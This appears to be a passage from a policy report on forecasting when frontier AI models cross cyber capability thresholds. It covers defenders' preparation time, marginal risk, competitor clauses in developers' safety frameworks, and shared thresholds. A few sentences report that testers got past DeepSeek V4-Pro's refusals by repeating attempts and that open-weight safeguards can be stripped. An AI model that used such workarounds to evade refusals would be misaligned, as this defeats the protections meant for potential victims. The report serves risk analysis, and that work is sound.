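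Following one developer also works when the leading developers release similar models at about the same time. On the May scores, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all passed 155 within two weeks in February 2026, so any one of them would have given nearly the same date. But after the September revision, the same three crossings were spread over eight months. Close release dates help only if the models clear the threshold by more than the likely error in their scores.

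Long gaps between releases cause some of the largest forecast errors. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.13 in April 2025. Meta's next record came a year later, when Muse Spark scored 155.11 and passed all three thresholds on the same day. A line through Meta's last two records before Muse Spark would have predicted that the company would pass 150 in February 2028. A line through its four records since Llama 2 gives July 2026, much closer to the actual date of 8 April 2026. With so few releases, the choice of starting point can move the forecast by more than a year and a half.

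A forecast based on one developer's scores also cannot account for models from other companies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.86 in January 2025, and Meta first reached that level 443 days later with Muse Spark, a closed model. However, new companies often start too far behind to affect the frontier. Thinking Machines' first scored models entered the index in July 2026, and the better of them scored 150.17, which GPT-5 had nearly matched 11 months earlier.

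Tracking one country's models can be as misleading as tracking one company's. Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Tracking only Chinese models would therefore give dates that are too late for most general thresholds. For someone who needs downloadable weights, tracking only American models would often be worse, since Chinese companies have made most of the recent leading open-weight models.

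### The further shift from combining models

All these dates assume that one model must reach the threshold by itself. An actor who can use different models for different subtasks may cross it earlier, but nobody appears to have published a forecast of when the composite frontier would cross it on a hazardous project.

Estimating such a date would require a series of scores over time for each subtask and a measure of what the project loses in hand-offs between models. The Cyber-ECI gives each model a single score, so it doesn't show which model is best for each subtask. ExploitGym shows which tasks each model solved, but it compares models at only one point in time. The experiments on hand-offs used harmless tasks.

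ExploitGym still gives a rough idea of the possible shift. Mythos Preview solved 37 more tasks than GPT-5.5. After allowing for their release dates, the two models are about three and a half months of progress apart on the Cyber-ECI, so a month of progress corresponds to 10 or 11 tasks.

Choosing between the two models by type of target would have added 10 tasks to Mythos Preview's total, equivalent to about one month of progress. Running all seven models on every task added 33, equivalent to about three months, though part of that gain comes from making more attempts.

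This conversion is based on two models whose leads over the trend are uncertain by several months. It also treats exploits as separate jobs, as they are for an attacker who needs only one to work, so it applies poorly to projects in which every subtask must succeed.

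## What the forecast is used for: preparation time and marginal risk

A forecast for the whole pool of models helps answer two questions that depend on what every company has released. Defenders want to know how long they have before other people can use a new capability without safeguards. Developers and regulators want to know how much one more release would add to the harm people can already do.

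### How long defenders have

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time". During this window, defenders who can use the best closed models can act before others get the same cyber capabilities without the same safeguards. For a particular defender,

preparation time = date the capability is available without working safeguards − date the defender can first use it

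The window usually closes when a comparable open-weight model comes out, because users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task in AISI's tests, but testers needed only a few repeat attempts to get past the refusals. The window closes sooner if someone publishes a reliable way around a closed model's filters.

Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 give a rough example of preparation time. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview by 7 April 2026, and Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. If the two models are equally good at writing exploits, those partners had at least 20 weeks to prepare, and the organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most 12. Organisations outside the programme had no preparation time in this sense, because the public version of Anthropic's model passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker one.

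Planners don't know when the window will close, so they need a range of possible waits. Suppose a hospital needs 180 days to replace its unsupported computers. Five of the six waits measured earlier from the ECI record were longer than that, so the hospital has about a five-in-six chance of finishing in time if it starts when the closed model appears. If it starts 60 days later, only two of the six waits are long enough, and the chance falls to one in three. Those waits are for general ability, and AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks is a reason to plan for a short wait.

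A forecast also gives defenders notice before a closed model crosses the threshold. If a forecaster expects that to happen in eight months, the hospital has those eight months to prepare, plus however long an open-weight model then takes to reach the same threshold.

In June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US urged organisations to act quickly. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They recommended five steps:

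- disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed
- install security updates faster
- deal with unsupported systems
- limit who can reach critical ones
- rehearse the response to a breach

They gave no number of months and did not mention open-weight models, so their statement supports urgency but no particular estimate of the window.

Uren reads the statement as accepting that governments can no longer keep offensive AI away from malicious users. He wants policy to prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The agencies did not go that far, although all their advice concerns defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The company wants governments to help give defenders advanced AI and to fix old problems such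 as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

Preparation time helps less when defences are slow to build. Google argues that automated defence and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model with dangerous cyber capabilities, but that defences against some chemical and biological threats are hard to build. A few months may be enough to update most of a company's software, but not to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

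### What one more release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. If A is the set of models that an actor can already use, and m is the new model,

marginal risk of m = expected harm with A and m − expected harm with A alone

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service and lower for access limited to vetted users, and it can be higher than 1 for open weights.

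The marginal risk can be large even when a new model improves on only one subtask. In this invented project, all four subtasks must succeed:

| Subtask | Best model already available | New model | Best after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The new model adds two percentage points on A and nothing on B or D. Its average across the subtasks is 60.5%, lower than the 66.3% that actors could already get by picking the best model for each. But it improves C, the subtask most likely to make the project fail, and so raises the chance of completing the project from about 3% to 40%. With ten attempts a year and $50 million of damage per success, expected annual harm rises from $16 million to $199 million.

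A developer that tested the new model alone and compared it with the existing pool would find a gain of about 8 percentage points instead of 37. The table assumes that the subtasks succeed independently and that hand-offs don't reduce the chance of success. If an actor uses the new model only for C, and each of the two hand-offs preserves 90% of the chance of success, the project succeeds about 31% of the time, which is still ten times the original chance.

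To make this calculation before a release, a developer needs to know the best score that will be available on each subtask by the planned release date. The developer can estimate it by extrapolating each subtask's running maximum to that date.

### When a rival has released a comparable model

If anyone can download an equally capable model, strict filters on a new closed model may prevent little harm while still blocking legitimate users. Some companies' safety frameworks therefore let them consider rivals' releases.

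The strictest conditions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which was still in use in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if it

- judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
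- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

Google's framework, updated in April 2026, is more permissive. When Google decides whether the remaining misuse risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also protect a model's weights less than it normally recommends, provided it at least matches other developers' protection of similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, has to stay ahead of its rivals on security. An internal review at Google must still approve the remaining risk before an outside release, with a written safety case if the model has reached one of Google's critical levels.

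*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar clause from Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and set out its commitments about competitors in an appendix, which it kept in the version that took effect in July.

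Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Three of the six, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so less explicitly in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft, for example, considered how much a model added to the open-weight models people could already use.

A company that relies on such a clause has to know that the rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not add much risk. All of these are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it would have known less about a competitor's model.

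Williams and colleagues argue that, even with perfect information, misuse risk stays the same only if malicious users already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold. The pooled results on ExploitGym support this view, because the two strongest models often solved different tasks.

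### How small steps add up

A more basic problem with marginal risk is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose regulators accept any release that adds less than $20 million a year in expected harm. Twenty releases that each add $15 million would all pass, but together they would add $300 million a year. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

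The measure can also fail when two companies release equally capable models in the same week. Each company can argue that its model adds nothing because the other's is available, even though the capability was unavailable a week earlier. Meta's 2025 framework had this problem because it classed a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under that rule, it could fail to class either of two interchangeable models as critical.

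Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every company liable.

Safeguards can weaken in the same way. If companies may relax their safeguards when a rival does, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival slows this process but does not stop it, because an even less careful company could enter later. OpenAI's condition about overall risk protects better, if the company measures the increase in risk from the level before anyone relaxed their safeguards. If it measures from the latest release, small increases can still add up.

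Defenders of marginal risk can fairly reply that a company cannot undo someone else's release. Once capable open weights are public, keeping another model behind strict filters may achieve little. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is closed, because the rival can still improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that had relaxed its own safeguards in response would then need to tighten them again, and none of the clauses described here requires that.

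### Fixed baselines, shared thresholds and limits on the total

One remedy is to measure every model against the same baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between standards fixed at a past date and assessments of what each model adds. Companies already use fixed baselines for some thresholds. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical risk covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI.

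With these baselines, a rival's release cannot make a dangerous model count as safe. But both companies can take rivals into account when they choose safeguards, so protection can vary even when the threshold is fixed. Regulators also cannot tell from a fixed baseline whether holding back one more model would prevent any harm, so they need the marginal figure for that.

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all developers would share, along with a common way to measure them. Any company could set stricter ones. A shared minimum would remove a company's excuse for following a rival below it, and outsiders could check whether a model had crossed it.

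Companies are far from this, as their existing cyber thresholds show. OpenAI defines its "High" level by what a model can do, while Google defines its single level by the additional harm expected, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anterola and colleagues still judge the two levels similar enough to combine. OpenAI's "Critical" level had no counterpart at Google, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold at all.

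The proposal translates these levels into expected harm per year, but the data are poor. It starts by estimating that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. A rise of $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central estimate, far too small to detect in the annual total. Regulators would have to rely on modelled attack numbers and success rates, for which Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values. For biology, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

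A shared minimum for each model still would not limit the total, because many models could stay just below it. A limit on total expected harm would address this. In the earlier example, the seventh release would exceed a limit set $100 million above a fixed starting point. The calculation would have to cover the whole pool of models, because adding up their separate scores would miss what they can do together.

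Such a limit may be unfair to the seventh developer, which would be held back partly for what the other six had done. Blocking the seventh model would also leave the first six in use. Someone would have to track the total, divide the remaining allowance and decide what to do about models that nobody can recall. Companies' own frameworks give regulators little to build on. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve they studied below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

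Developers have taken some steps towards shared rules and fuller risk reporting. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's periodic risk reports are supposed to give the overall risk even when its own models add little to it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate at a series of agreed capability limits, but has not said exactly what those limits should be.

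### What a developer's own forecast is for

A developer still needs to predict when its own models will cross a threshold, because it has to protect them before release. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that the company forecasts will reach it. These safeguards take time to build and take up computing power that the company could otherwise use for training.

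For example, OpenAI judged on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might meet the threshold for cybersecurity. It then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required stricter isolation for Astra's training and tests, many of which stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that the model met the threshold. An earlier forecast of that date could have given OpenAI more time to prepare.

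A forecast for all accessible models could not have replaced OpenAI's forecast for its own. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April, but OpenAI could not infer from that when its own research computers would need stronger isolation. A developer also has to judge when its weights will become worth stealing and when to schedule its tests. Google sets alert levels below its critical levels for this reason, and may lower the alert levels or test more often if its models are improving too fast for the existing margin.

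To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to forecast both when its own model will cross a capability threshold and when a comparable open-weight model will be available. If it expects its own model to cross the threshold in March and the open-weight model to arrive in February, the release may add little risk. If the open-weight model is delayed until September, the March release could make the capability public six months earlier.
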